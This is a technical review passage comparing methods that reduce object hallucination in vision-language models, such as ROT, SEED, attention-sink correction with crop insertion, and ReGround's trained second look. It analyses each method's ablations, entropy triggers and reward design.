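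Du and colleagues start by comparing the words LLaVA-1.5-7B generates with their text and image context. At each layer, they took an attention-weighted average of the previous layer's hidden states over the text tokens to get a text context vector $C_T$, and did the same over the image tokens to get a visual context vector $C_V$. In captions for 3,000 test cases, words for objects not in the image had a lower cosine similarity to both vectors than other words did. If hallucination came only from relying too much on the text, we would expect those words to be closer to the text vector.

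In layers 6 to 26, ROT adds up the two shortfalls in similarity:

$$E = (1 - \cos(h, C_T)) + (1 - \cos(h, C_V))$$

For a hallucinated "bench" in one caption, the similarities were 0.41 and 0.24, so *E* was 1.35. For "fence", which was in the picture, *E* was 1.10. When *E* reaches a threshold, ROT turns the hidden state toward a mixture of the two context vectors, weighted 56% to text and 44% to the image. Du and colleagues don't give the threshold's value.

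If θ is the angle between the hidden state and this target, ROT turns the hidden state by βθ and leaves its length unchanged. For example, if the hidden state is (2, 0), the target direction is 60 degrees away and β is 0.5, the hidden state turns by 30 degrees to (1.73, 1.00), which still has length 2. Averaging the original hidden state with (1, 1.73), a vector of the same length in the target direction, would give (1.50, 0.87), which points the same way as the rotated state but has length 1.73.

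For LLaVA, β is much smaller, at 0.062. In the example, the hidden state turns by 3.7 degrees to (1.996, 0.130). Mixing in 6.2% of the target vector would shorten the hidden state by about 3%, which is small but could build up over many layers. LLaVA rescales each hidden state to a standard size before the feed-forward step, so that step depends only on direction. Du and colleagues did not compare rotation with simple mixing, so there's no evidence that keeping the length matters.

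ROT also makes less use of the image than MemVR. The visual context vector comes from image tokens already in the context, weighted by the attention the layer has just computed, so it can strengthen what the layer took from the image but can't add a patch the layer ignored.

#### Rotation and smoothing

Above layer 26, ROT replaces each hidden state with a mix of 51% of the previous layer's state and 49% of the current one. Since each layer adds to the state below it, this roughly halves what the last few layers contribute. This step uses no image features, yet it accounts for much of the improvement. The table gives CHAIR-S scores.

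| Version | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 54.5 | 24.2 |
| Smoothing only | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| Rotation only | 38.2 | 21.9 |
| Both (ROT) | 33.0 | 21.4 |

In LLaVA, smoothing alone accounted for 14.0 of the 21.5 points, and adding rotation accounted for the other 7.5. Rotation mattered more in Qwen2-VL. Du and colleagues did not test rotation toward the text vector or the visual vector alone, so the image's share of the benefit is unknown.

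They list separate CHAIR settings for each model, some to three decimal places, and don't mention a separate set of images for tuning. If they tuned on the test captions, the CHAIR gains are probably overstated. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 0.3 to 1.9 points.

Lower hallucination scores may also hide a loss of quality. One of the paper's successful captions says twice that a skateboarder is in the air, then adds that his skateboard is too. Another repeatedly mentions the city and its tall building. Turning the hidden state toward the average of earlier text could encourage such repetition, which CHAIR doesn't penalize.

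### Selective against whole-image injection

| | AIR | RVSD | ROT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Crops that match the image's most distinctive tokens | Set-aside tokens most similar to the current hidden state | Weights from the layer's own attention |
| Layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26–32 | One layer from 6 to 27 | 6–26, with smoothing above |
| Added time | 23% per caption | Almost none | Not reported |
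| Change in CHAIR-S | 22.0 → 18.4 | 52.8 → 38.4 | 54.4 → 33.0 |
| Gain due to selection | 3.9 points over random crops | Not isolated | Not isolated |

The changes in CHAIR-S aren't comparable across columns, because AIR's captions stopped at 64 tokens while RVSD's could run to 1,024.

Two of the three groups compared their method with MemVR's whole-image injection. In Du and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S was 50.4 with MemVR and 33.0 with ROT, but much of ROT's gain came from smoothing, which doesn't select image features. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on the same model, CHAIR-S was 22.0 for the ordinary model, 21.6 for MemVR and 18.4 for AIR. In captions of up to 256 tokens, CHAIR-I was 13.4 for the ordinary model, 13.2 for MemVR and 10.0 for AIR. But MemVR did better on MME, with 1,891 points to AIR's 1,877, and on some of the POPE questions. AIR and MemVR also inject features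 at different layers and add them in different ways, and AIR's method description includes no uncertainty trigger. A cleaner test would have AIR inject all 12 crops and change nothing else.

All the results for AIR, RVSD and ROT come from the papers that introduced them. Other groups have tested MemVR, but they were promoting rival methods. Du and colleagues found that MemVR lowered CHAIR-S by 4.0 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B but raised it by 0.8 in the 13B version. Zhu and colleagues measured a 22% slowdown for MemVR, much more than the 4% per token that Zou and colleagues reported. RVSD's baselines include neither MemVR nor AIR, and ROT's don't include AIR, so the four methods have no common ranking. None of the three groups tested a model that reasons at length before it answers, which Zhu and colleagues leave to future work.

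## Using uncertainty to decide when to look again

A fixed schedule brings the image back after a set amount of text, whether or not the model needs it. An uncertainty trigger brings it back when the next-token distribution has high entropy, on the assumption that the model lacks visual evidence at that point. MemVR applies this trigger across layers while computing a single token, and *See Only When Needed* (2026) uses it to decide when to amplify attention to the original image tokens. Two other methods from 2026 track the entropy of the model's final prediction from token to token.

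Such a trigger can work only if high entropy predicts errors, those errors are about the image, and a second look corrects them. Suppose the kitchen photograph shows four cups, and the model makes these two predictions while reasoning about it.

| Point in the answer | Next-token probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a new sentence | "So" 0.4, "Therefore" 0.3, "Thus" 0.2, "Hence" 0.1 | 1.28 nats |
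| "The number of cups is …" | "three" 0.97, "four" 0.02, "two" 0.01 | 0.15 nats |

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and 1 nat corresponds to a choice between about 2.7 equally likely words. With a threshold of 1 nat, the trigger fires at the start of the sentence, which is a false alarm because any of the four words would do and the image is irrelevant. It then misses the error when the model miscounts the cups. No threshold gets both cases right, because the harmless choice has the higher entropy.

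### What high entropy picks out

In captions, higher entropy predicts errors on average. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports a mean entropy of 3.27 for 589 hallucinated nouns and 1.95 for 2,949 correct ones. But these averages don't show how many hallucinated nouns had low entropy, and an entropy-based trigger would miss those.

High entropy is a weaker sign that the model needs the image. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that high-entropy tokens often introduce checks, corrections or analysis, and that removing the image changes their hidden states relatively little. *PEAR* (2026) found similar expressions among the high-entropy tokens that depended little on the image, while the most image-dependent tokens named visual entities and geometric attributes. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025)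 reports that strongly image-dependent tokens are also rare.

An alarm at a word like "Wait" can still be correct. The model may be about to write "Wait" because its algebra conflicts with an earlier misreading of the figure. A second look could then help, even though the word itself doesn't depend on the image.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, measured the overlap between uncertainty and image dependence. They measured image dependence by how much the model's prediction for each token changed when noise was added to the image. The fifth of tokens with the highest entropy included 59% of the fifth that were most sensitive to the noise. A random fifth would have included only 20%, so entropy does carry information about where the image matters, although Jin and colleagues present the result as a failure. A trigger that selected the highest-entropy fifth would still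 miss 41% of the image-sensitive tokens, and because the two groups are the same size, 41% of the tokens it selected would not be in the image-sensitive group.

Some of those misses would be harmless. Jin and colleagues explain that visual evidence makes a prediction more confident by ruling out alternatives, so a low-entropy token may be one where the model has already used the image well. They measured sensitivity to the image rather than errors, and used the measurements to choose tokens for training. Reinforcement learning on only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an average of 56.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for training on all tokens and 58.8 for choosing tokens by both entropy and image sensitivity.

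A decoding trigger could combine the two signals in the same way, but it would have to run the model on a second image for every token. Other methods need less computation. *ARES* (2025) found that averaging entropy over several tokens detects reasoning-critical moments better than single-token entropy, which is oversensitive to wording, although windows of 16 to 32 tokens dilute the signal. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) measures how widely support for the predicted word spreads across the image tokens, and *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) measures the spread of attention across objects in the image. Either measure could in principle distinguish uncertainty about an object in the image, such as a cup, from uncertainty about a connecting word such as "Therefore".

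### Entropy over time

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, argue that entropy at a single token is not informative enough, and that how it changes over the answer matters more. When they had Qwen3-VL-8B reason through 2,000 visual questions, average entropy was higher throughout for the questions it got right, the reverse of the assumption behind a simple uncertainty trigger. They conclude that long confident stretches can mean the model has settled on an answer too early.

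The attention measurements fit the idea of visual forgetting just as poorly. Correct answers began with more attention to the image, which then fell quickly, while wrong answers kept more attention on the image in later stages. This fits better with a model that reads the image early and then works from the text it has already generated.

#### The trigger

Their method, SEED, monitors the answer from token 5 to token 60. It intervenes when the entropy is below its average so far but has just risen sharply:

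$$H_t < \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i<t} H_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_t - H_{t-1} > 0.25$$

Suppose the entropy has averaged 0.9. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 triggers SEED, but a rise from 0.5 to 1.6 doesn't, because 1.6 is above the average. SEED therefore doesn't trigger on the most uncertain tokens, which should avoid many false alarms over wording. But it can't catch the miscounted cups, because entropy is never negative and so can't have risen by more than 0.25 to reach 0.15.

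To support the trigger, Deng and colleagues compared 763 hallucinated answers with 465 correct ones.

| | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy change at the first hallucinated token (random token if correct) | 0.012 | 0.245 |
| Longest low-entropy run, in tokens | 17.6 | 21.4 |
| Share of tokens with a sharp rise | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| Largest rise | 1.76 | 1.97 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but only the first is large, and the comparison behind it isn't quite fair. A hallucination starts at a word that makes a claim, whereas a random token in a correct answer may be "of" or the second half of a word. The first words of correct claims would have been a better control. Sharp rises are also nearly as common in correct answers as in hallucinated ones, so the trigger would have to rely mostly on the low-entropy condition to tell them apart. Deng and colleagues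 note that the link is a correlation and don't claim that the spikes cause hallucinations.

#### One vector for the whole image

SEED prepares its visual evidence before the answer begins. It takes the attention maps from the image encoder's last layer, averages them over the heads, and uses the result to give each image token $z_j$ a weight $w_j$. The weighted average is a single vector, which SEED adds to the hidden state at the language model's first layer for two tokens after each trigger:

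$$e_{\text{vis}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j z_j \qquad\qquad h'_t = h_t + \alpha\, e_{\text{vis}}$$

The strength α is 0.5. Image tokens normally enter at the first layer, so using that layer avoids the doubt about whether MemVR's middle layers can interpret them.

Llama-3.2-11B-Vision needs a different version of SEED because it reads the image through cross-attention. This version takes the visual vector from the first cross-attention layer and rescales it to match the magnitude of the hidden state, so that α means the same as in the other models.

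The vector is the same for every question, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Because it is an average, it might convey that the photograph shows a kitchen with cups, but probably not how many cups there are.

#### Results

The table gives scores without and with SEED. V\* has questions about small details in high-resolution images, MMVP about features that image encoders tend to miss, and VisOnly about geometric properties. M³CoT contains multi-step reasoning problems.

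| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 73.8 → 83.3 | 68.1 → 76.8 | 50.3 → 57.6 |
| MMVP | 76.2 → 76.3 | 76.3 → 77.3 | 62.3 → 61.3 |
| VisOnly, synthetic | 42.2 → 47.0 | 42.1 → 45.6 | 25.0 → 28.0 |
| VisOnly, real | 54.6 → 54.4 | 52.2 → 56.4 | 33.4 → 36.9 |
| M³CoT | 78.2 → 80.0 | 76.8 → 78.0 | 64.7 → 67.6 |
| HallusionBench | 58.5 → 59.3 | 54.8 → 54.8 | 42.4 → 46.4 |
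| POPE, random | 90.3 → 97.4 | 90.9 → 98.5 | 91.3 → 91.1 |
| POPE, adversarial | 86.4 → 85.1 | 88.0 → 90.4 | 85.0 → 83.3 |

Most scores rose, and each token took about 5% longer. The biggest gains came on V\*, which has only 191 questions, so the 8B model's gain of 9.4 points amounts to 18 answers. It's odd that an average over the whole image helps most with small details. Using a vector of the same size from a different photograph would show whether the visual content is responsible for the gains, but the ablations don't include this test.

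One ablation on M³CoT gave all image tokens equal attention and gained 2.0 points, slightly more than SEED's 1.8, but ran at a quarter of the speed. SEED is also more sensitive to its settings than Deng and colleagues suggest. Lowering the entropy threshold from 0.25 to 0.225 cut its gain from 1.7 points to 0.2, and lowering α from 0.5 to 0.4 cut the gain to 0.1, or one question out of 1,110.

#### Whether the second look corrects the errors

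Llama's results on the adversarial questions, POPE's hardest set, show most directly what happens after a trigger. The table covers the answers that were wrong before SEED, after it, or both.

| Ordinary model → SEED | Questions | Trigger ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Right → wrong | 454 | 46% |
| Wrong → right | 408 | 43% |
| Wrong → wrong | 729 | 60% |

SEED triggered most often on the questions it failed to correct. Its signal may well have identified difficult questions, but adding the image vector didn't solve them. More than half of the ordinary model's 1,137 errors (610) were answers in the wrong format, which visual evidence would not fix.

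The trigger ratios appear to give the share of questions with at least one intervention. If so, more than half of the changed answers came from questions with no intervention, and something other than SEED, such as randomness in decoding, would have to explain those changes.

SEED also monitors only the early part of an answer. Deng and colleagues stop at token 60 because errors were concentrated in the first fifth of the text in the 270 answers they examined. Their longest answers were 512 tokens, so the results don't show whether entropy could be used to decide when to look again in a chain of several thousand tokens.

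### Inserting a crop at the first uncertain token

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, use a simpler trigger but give much more detailed evidence. When the model becomes uncertain, they insert an enlarged crop of the region that received the most attention from the question. They first have to correct the attention map, because some of the most-attended image tokens are unrelated to the question.

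#### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. Softmax weights sum to one, so a head must distribute all of its attention even when no token is relevant. In many language models, much of this attention goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero and so adds little to the output.

Image tokens can become sinks too. Zhang, Martin and colleagues count an image token as a sink if it lies outside the object in question and receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the question attended to all image tokens equally. In the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B where sinks were strongest, about four such tokens per image received 66% of the attention within the image. Across the four affected models with ordinary full attention, sinks received 29% to 77% of this attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention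 output. A high attention share can therefore go mostly to tokens that contribute little, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of how much a model relies on the image.

An image token is a sink because its key points in the same direction as the text sink's key. Removing this direction from the sink keys in Qwen3-VL-8B reduced the sinks' share of attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key made them receive 97% of the attention within the image.

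To clean the map, the method finds image keys that are closely aligned with the text sink's key and changes only their component along that direction. If *û* is the direction, the new key is

$$k' = k - \left(\langle k, \hat{u}\rangle - m\right)\hat{u}$$

where *m* is the median of ⟨*k*, *û*⟩ over all image tokens. For example, if *û* is (1, 0), a sink key is (9, 2) and the median is 1, the new key is (1, 2). The sink loses its unusual attraction but keeps the rest of its key and its value.

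In the four full-attention models with strong sinks, the freed attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points. Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never on the object in question, but afterward it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. In Gemma 4, however, the image sinks carry useful information, so the method leaves its keys unchanged and reads its attention from other layers.

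#### Choosing and inserting the region

The second look then works as follows:

1. Before reasoning starts, the method processes the prompt once with the edited keys and records the attention from the question to the image in two middle layers.
2. It slides a window, one-third of the image's width and height, over this map and picks the position with the most attention.
3. During the reasoning, it waits at least 32 tokens, then fires at the first token whose entropy exceeds 1 nat. It fires at most once per question.
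4. It cuts the chosen window from the original picture, encodes it as a second image, and inserts it followed by the words "Looking at this region again,".

The edit is used only to choose the crop, so the model that writes the answer keeps its original keys. The reasoning affects when the crop is inserted but not which region it shows. If a different detail becomes important later in the reasoning, the crop will still show what the question pointed to at the start.

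#### Gains and the control for region

The researchers tested ten models on V\*, two versions of HR-Bench, and MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader set of questions about high-resolution images. The crop raised 39 of the 40 scores, and the average gain across all 40 was 4.3 points.

| Average over ten models | Without the crop | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| V\* | 66.0 | +6.4 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 68.0 | +2.8 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 61.4 | +5.9 |
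| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.5 | +2.1 |

Choosing the crop from the uncleaned map is a good control because the timing rule and the added phrase stay the same. In the three models whose maps sinks damaged most (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B and Pixtral-12B), the average gain was about 3.5 points with the cleaned map and 0.8 with the uncleaned one. On V\*, the crop for Qwen3-VL-8B missed the target in 10% of cases with the cleaned map and 78% with the uncleaned one. So cropping the correct region matters, and the scratchpad effect of extra tokens can't explain most of the gain in these models.

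But much of the benefit probably comes from new pixels. Qwen3-VL first receives an HR-Bench 8K image at about a third of its original number of pixels, and the crop restores the missing detail. All three Qwen3-VL models improved significantly on that benchmark. On V\*, where the whole image already fits, they gained 1.6 to 3.7 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. So the benefit of looking again at something the model has already received in full is small and uncertain.

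On V\* and HR-Bench, the second look corrected 1,997 wrong answers but also made 1,181 right answers wrong. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the model samples its words and its reasoning diverges after the insertion.

### Whether the timing matters

The trigger was barely selective. It fired on more than 90% of questions on every benchmark for six of the ten models, and on every question for InternVL3.5-2B. This is expected, since the rule needs only one uncertain token. If 2% of tokens exceed the threshold independently of each other, a 200-token chain has a 98% chance of containing at least one. Zhang, Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is close to an unconditional second look for these models, and that they have no control that always triggers or triggers at a random step. Deng and colleagues don't report one either.

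Entropy could still save computation. Qwen3-VL-8B received no crop on about 40% of V\* questions, so it didn't have to process a second image for them. Nobody tested how the model would have answered those questions with a crop, so it is unknown whether the trigger skipped the right ones.

Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025) come closest to a timing control in *When to Think and When to Look*. They insert a phrase such as "Looking back at the image", but no image tokens. They first measured how much each word in a chain of reasoning depended on the image by comparing the real image with noise and with no image. From this they compiled a list of phrases that tend to appear when the model responds to the presence of an image but not to its content, and they added expressions such as "hmm" and "wait". During generation, their trigger matches phrases on this list and doesn't compute entropy.

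They compared this trigger with inserting the phrase periodically, using five settings labelled *n* = 1 to 5.

| Model | No insertion | Periodic, *n* = 1 to 5 | Uncertainty trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 59.3 | 51.1, 53.8, 54.5, 59.1, 57.7 | 61.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 57.8 | 52.2, 54.9, 54.0, 60.4, 56.9 | 59.2 |

Most periodic settings did worse than leaving the model alone, which suggests that badly timed interruptions can disrupt reasoning. Bi and colleagues conclude that periodic insertion is consistently worse than their trigger, but InternVL scored higher with *n* = 4 than with the trigger. They don't say whether any periodic setting inserted the phrase as often as the trigger did. Qwen's scores of 59.3 and 61.6 match its results for Design, one of 30 subjects in the MMMU benchmark, while its overall scores were 67.0 and 69.7. If the periodic scores cover all subjects, the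 Qwen comparison is invalid.

These experiments also don't count how many visual mistakes occur at low entropy, so it is unknown what share of mistakes would remain even if every second look worked perfectly. The effect of timing would be easier to test, by inserting the same crop after exactly 32 tokens on every question. For InternVL3.5-2B, this rule would insert as many crops as the entropy trigger, so any difference in accuracy beyond sampling noise would come from the timing.

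## Training a model to request a second look

Entropy triggers fired on almost every question for some models, and entropy doesn't show what the model should check. A model can instead learn to request a second look and write down what to check. *ReGround* (Peng, Lv and Hu, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this. The model first reasons through the question. It can then write a diagnostic cue, such as a doubt about whether two lines are parallel. The cue triggers a second look, in which the model receives the whole image again, reasons afresh and gives its final answer.

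### Selecting the training examples

Peng and colleagues had the untrained model answer questions from ten datasets, which covered charts, documents, geometry, science and counting. Three checks then decided which answers needed a second look:

1. A wrong answer always got one.
2. A right answer got one if its reasoning didn't seem to rest on the image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model from the same family, judged this. The reasoning had to name the relevant visual details, use them to rule out other options, avoid speculative wording and tie the answer to something visible.
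3. A right answer that passed the second check got one at random, with a stated probability of 15%, so that the model would also learn from second looks that merely confirm an answer.

The remaining answers became examples of restraint, in which the model answers without looking again.

| First answer | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 14,106 | 20.6% |
| Right, but judged ungrounded | 12,463 | 18.2% |
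| Right, randomly chosen for checking | 8,149 | 11.9% |
| Right, no second look | 33,759 | 49.3% |

The second check partly measures difficulty. For geometry problems, the judge's prompt allowed an answer to skip the second look only if the solution had at most two steps and avoided "high-risk" topics such as parallel lines and circle theorems. A three-step solution would fail the check even if it contained no errors about the figure. Peng and colleagues haven't compared the judge's decisions with human ones, though the judge affects only the training data, not the benchmark scores.

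### From the cue to the revised answer

The 72B model also wrote the cues for the training examples. Each cue was a short first-person reflection that began with something like "Wait" and named what to look at, without giving the answer or correcting a number. The example then continued with the image and a new round of reasoning. Peng and colleagues kept only examples that ended in the right answer. After training, the 7B model writes its own cues without the 72B model.

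Because the second copy of the image comes after the cue, its tokens can attend to both the cue and the first round of reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to name the largest and most anterior part of each cerebral hemisphere, and the model first picks the motor cortex. It then generates a cue about whether that label covers the whole front region or only a strip within a larger lobe. After the second look, it correctly answers "frontal lobe". But the cue already contains most of the correction, and the answer is textbook knowledge, so the image may have contributed little.

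### The two training stages

The model first learned to imitate the 68,477 examples. Peng and colleagues then used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Apart from a tiny penalty for bad formatting, the reward was

$$R = 0.5\,I_{\text{look}} + 0.7\,\bigl(I_{\text{right}} - 0.14\,I_{\text{look}}I_{\text{right}} - 0.14\bigr)$$

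where $I_{\text{look}}$ is 1 if the model took a valid second look and $I_{\text{right}}$ is 1 if its final answer was right. Otherwise they are 0. This gives four cases:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Second look | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| No second look | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Peng and colleagues intended this reward to keep requests for a second look from disappearing early in training and to discourage guessing without visual evidence. But it also encourages unnecessary requests. A model that is certain to answer correctly without a second look receives 0.6. If it looks again, it receives more than 0.6 on average as long as its chance of answering correctly stays above one in three.

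The trigger rate settled at 30% to 50% during training, even though one would expect the model to learn to look again every time. The reward can't explain the lower rate. It probably came from the supervised examples, whose influence GRPO preserved to some extent by penalizing large departures from the supervised model.

### What the image contributes

ReGround raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on all eight benchmarks in the study, including MathVista (68.2 to 72.0) and HallusionBench (64.7 to 71.5). Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with the same settings, gained 1.1 to 3.4 points on each. To find out what caused the improvement, Peng and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives their gains in points over the untrained model.

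| Training | MathVista | MathVision | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same examples merged into one round | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| Second round, text only | +0.9 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Second round with the image | +2.4 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Text only, then GRPO | +1.7 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| With the image, then GRPO | +3.8 | +2.8 | +6.8 |

The image helped on all three benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning. In the final model, it accounts for about half of the total gain. On HallusionBench, the 3.2-point advantage over the text-only version amounts to about 30 of the 951 answers in this test.

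This is a better comparison than most in this field, because the text-only model was trained separately and so had a chance to adapt. But no run used a blank image or the wrong photograph. Zhang and colleagues found that image tokens can help by giving the model room for computation, and this comparison can't separate that effect from the benefit of seeing the picture again.

### Whether the cue matters most

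Peng and colleagues conclude that whether a second look helps depends more on the quality of the diagnostic cue than on the look itself. To test this, they kept the points at which the model asked for the image the same and changed only the cue. The generic cue was "Please look at the image again carefully."

| Cue | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second look | 68.2 | 35.5 | 27.0 | 64.7 |
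| Generic | 67.4 | 36.1 | 27.2 | 62.6 |
| Model's own | 72.0 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 71.5 |
| Written by the 72B model | 72.4 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 73.3 |

On HallusionBench, the generic cue lowered the score by 2.1 points compared with no second look, while the model's own cue raised it by 6.8 and the 72B model's cue by 8.6. In one counting problem, the model first gave the right answer, nine. After the generic cue, it recounted, decided that a cyan cylinder might be yellow, and changed its answer to eight. After a cue about the material of one sphere and the presence of yellow objects, it confirmed nine.

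The scores without a second look come from the untrained model, so the 2.1-point loss combines the effect of the generic cue with everything else that training changed. A better baseline would be the trained model with its second look switched off.

A more serious problem is that the generic cue was unfamiliar to the model. It had trained on more than 34,000 second looks with first-person cues that named something to check, whereas the generic cue was a general instruction in someone else's voice. Replacing the model's own cue with the generic one lowered its HallusionBench score by 8.9 points, while removing the image lowered it by only 3.2. But Peng and colleagues retrained the model for the text-only condition and not for the generic cue, so the two results are weak evidence about whether the cue or the image matters more.

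The size of the loss also suggests that the generic cue disrupted the model. The trained model asked for a second look on about 16% of HallusionBench questions, or roughly 150. The gap between the generic cue and the 72B model's cue is 10.7 points, or about 102 questions. If the cue test used the same 150 second looks, the model with the generic cue got at most 48 of them right. Guessing would get about 75 right, since these are yes/no questions. An uninformative cue shouldn't make a model do much worse than chance, but an unfamiliar one might, for example by prompting it to reverse its first answer. Alternatively, this test may have used many more second looks than the trained model normally requests.

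Generic wording isn't harmful in itself. TVC's bridging sentence is just as vague, yet showing the image again with that sentence helped even a model that had never trained on a second image.

The difference between the two specific cues is better evidence that content matters, since both are in a familiar style, but it is much smaller, at 0.4 points on MathVista and 1.8 on HallusionBench. Some of it may also come from a hint in the 72B model's prompt. When that model wrote cues for wrong answers in the training data, the prompt identified the answers as wrong. If this test used the same prompt, the 72B model's cues could have reflected information that the 7B model didn't have.

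A fairer test would train a second model on generic cues, or give the existing model a cue written for a different question, which would have the usual style but point to the wrong detail. The results so far show that this model depends heavily on the kind of cue it learned to use, but not that a second look needs a specific cue to be useful.

### Looking again too often

Without the examples of restraint, the supervised model's trigger rate rose from about 32% to about 85%. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on MathVista, 0.8 on MathVision and 2.5 on HallusionBench. These examples made up half the training data, so having less data could explain some of the drop. Removing the smaller group of correct but "ungrounded" answers lowered accuracy slightly more, even though the trigger rate fell to about 22%.

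Peng and colleagues showed the harm more clearly by training versions of the model with different rewards for looking again, then counting how many MathVista answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Trigger rate | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 69.3 |
| 18.7% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 70.5 |
| 38.4% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 70.5 |
| 44.8% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 72.0 |
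| 63.5% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 69.0 |
| 74.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 67.7 |

Corrections stop increasing at a trigger rate of about 45%, while the damage more than triples. At 74%, the model does slightly worse than it did before training. Presumably the extra second looks fall mostly on answers that were already right, where they can only do harm.

The percentages in every row add up to the change from the untrained model's 68.2, so they may compare the trained model with the untrained one rather than the trained model's second answer with its first. The rewards also differed, and training that mainly rewards looking again does less to teach a model to answer correctly. Peng and colleagues compared the reward settings on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, which could make the chosen setting look a little better than it is.

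### The cost of a second look

Across MathVista, MathVision and HallusionBench, ReGround used 1.62 times as many tokens as the untrained model and took 1.76 times as long, or 1.39 seconds per question instead of 0.79. Accuracy rose from 61.2 to 66.1. Thyme, a model that writes and runs code to crop or enlarge images, scored 64.7 and took 2.41 seconds.

Only about a third of these questions got a second look, and those took 2.31 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 for the others. Peng and colleagues say that re-presenting an image adds about 518 tokens to the prompt, but this is an average over all questions, so each second look adds roughly 1,500. Pooling the image tokens, as TVC does, might reduce that number considerably.

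ReGround's answers are also short. They stayed between 200 and 450 tokens during reinforcement learning and averaged 476 in the efficiency comparison, including any second round. The experiments show that a model can learn to request a second look, but they don't test how well this works after thousands of tokens.

### Attention after the second copy

Peng and colleagues measured how widely attention spread over the image tokens in one middle layer. Across 2,510 answers with a second look, the entropy of this attention averaged 5.91 at the start of the first round, 4.29 at the end and 5.45 at the start of the second. It fell during the first round in 98.0% of cases and rose again in 94.4% after the image returned.

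They caution that entropy measures the breadth of attention, not grounding. A model that correctly focuses on one corner of a diagram would also have low entropy. The rebound may also have little to do with the second copy, since attention was broad at the start of the first round too. Measuring entropy in the text-only version at the same point would show whether any new round has this effect.

A more relevant measure, the share of image attention on the parts the cue mentions, rose in 83% of cases, by 4.7 percentage points on average. For a cue about whether line DE was parallel to line BC, attention to the two lines rose by 7 and 5 points.

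But the measure is somewhat circular. Peng and colleagues defined the relevant parts as the 20 image tokens that received the most attention from the cue's own words. These tokens could easily include attention sinks, and attention shortly after the cue may resemble the cue's attention even if neither is on the right object. Regions marked by people would be a stronger test.

### Training renewed attention without a second copy

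A model might also learn to return to the original image tokens without receiving another copy. Peng and colleagues describe *Look-Back* (2025) as training a model to write a special token and refocus on the original image. *Remember-R1* lists it among methods that bring the image back into the context, but Look-Back's subtitle, "Implicit Visual Re-focusing in MLLM Reasoning", fits Peng and colleagues' description better.

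In Peng and colleagues' comparison, Look-Back, which starts from the same base model as ReGround, scored 70.8 on MathVista and 69.8 on HallusionBench. Those scores are better than those of ReGround's text-only version after reinforcement learning (69.9 and 68.3) and about the same as those of its image version before reinforcement learning (70.6 and 69.7). The training data differed, so this isn't a controlled test, but it weakens the claim that a second copy is essential.

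*Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* describes *Qwen Look Again* (2025), usually called Qwen-LookAgain, as learning when to revisit the image, and groups it with methods that inject visual evidence during generation. That group also includes Reflection-V, which inserts nothing, so the grouping does not establish whether Qwen-LookAgain presents image tokens to the model again.

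#### Reasoning written with repeated access to the image

In *Look Again, Think Slowly*, Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Reflection-V on reasoning that repeatedly drew on the image. Many earlier datasets came from a text-only model reasoning over a caption, so the model never returned to the image. Jian and colleagues instead had a text-only reasoning model question a vision-language model. In the kitchen example, the reasoning model might ask how many cups there are, reason about the reply, then ask whether one is hidden behind the kettle. The exchange continued if the resulting answer was wrong. The researchers discarded problems solved after a single exchange and had the reasoning model rewrite the rest as one continuous chain.

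They then used GRPO and gave correct answers an extra reward equal to the attention to the image in the second half of the answer divided by that in the first half. The table gives the average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over five benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| No special data, no attention reward | 51.8 |
| Attention reward only | 52.6 |
| Special data only | 55.2 |
| Both (Reflection-V) | 56.4 |
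| Caption-based data and attention reward | 52.2 |

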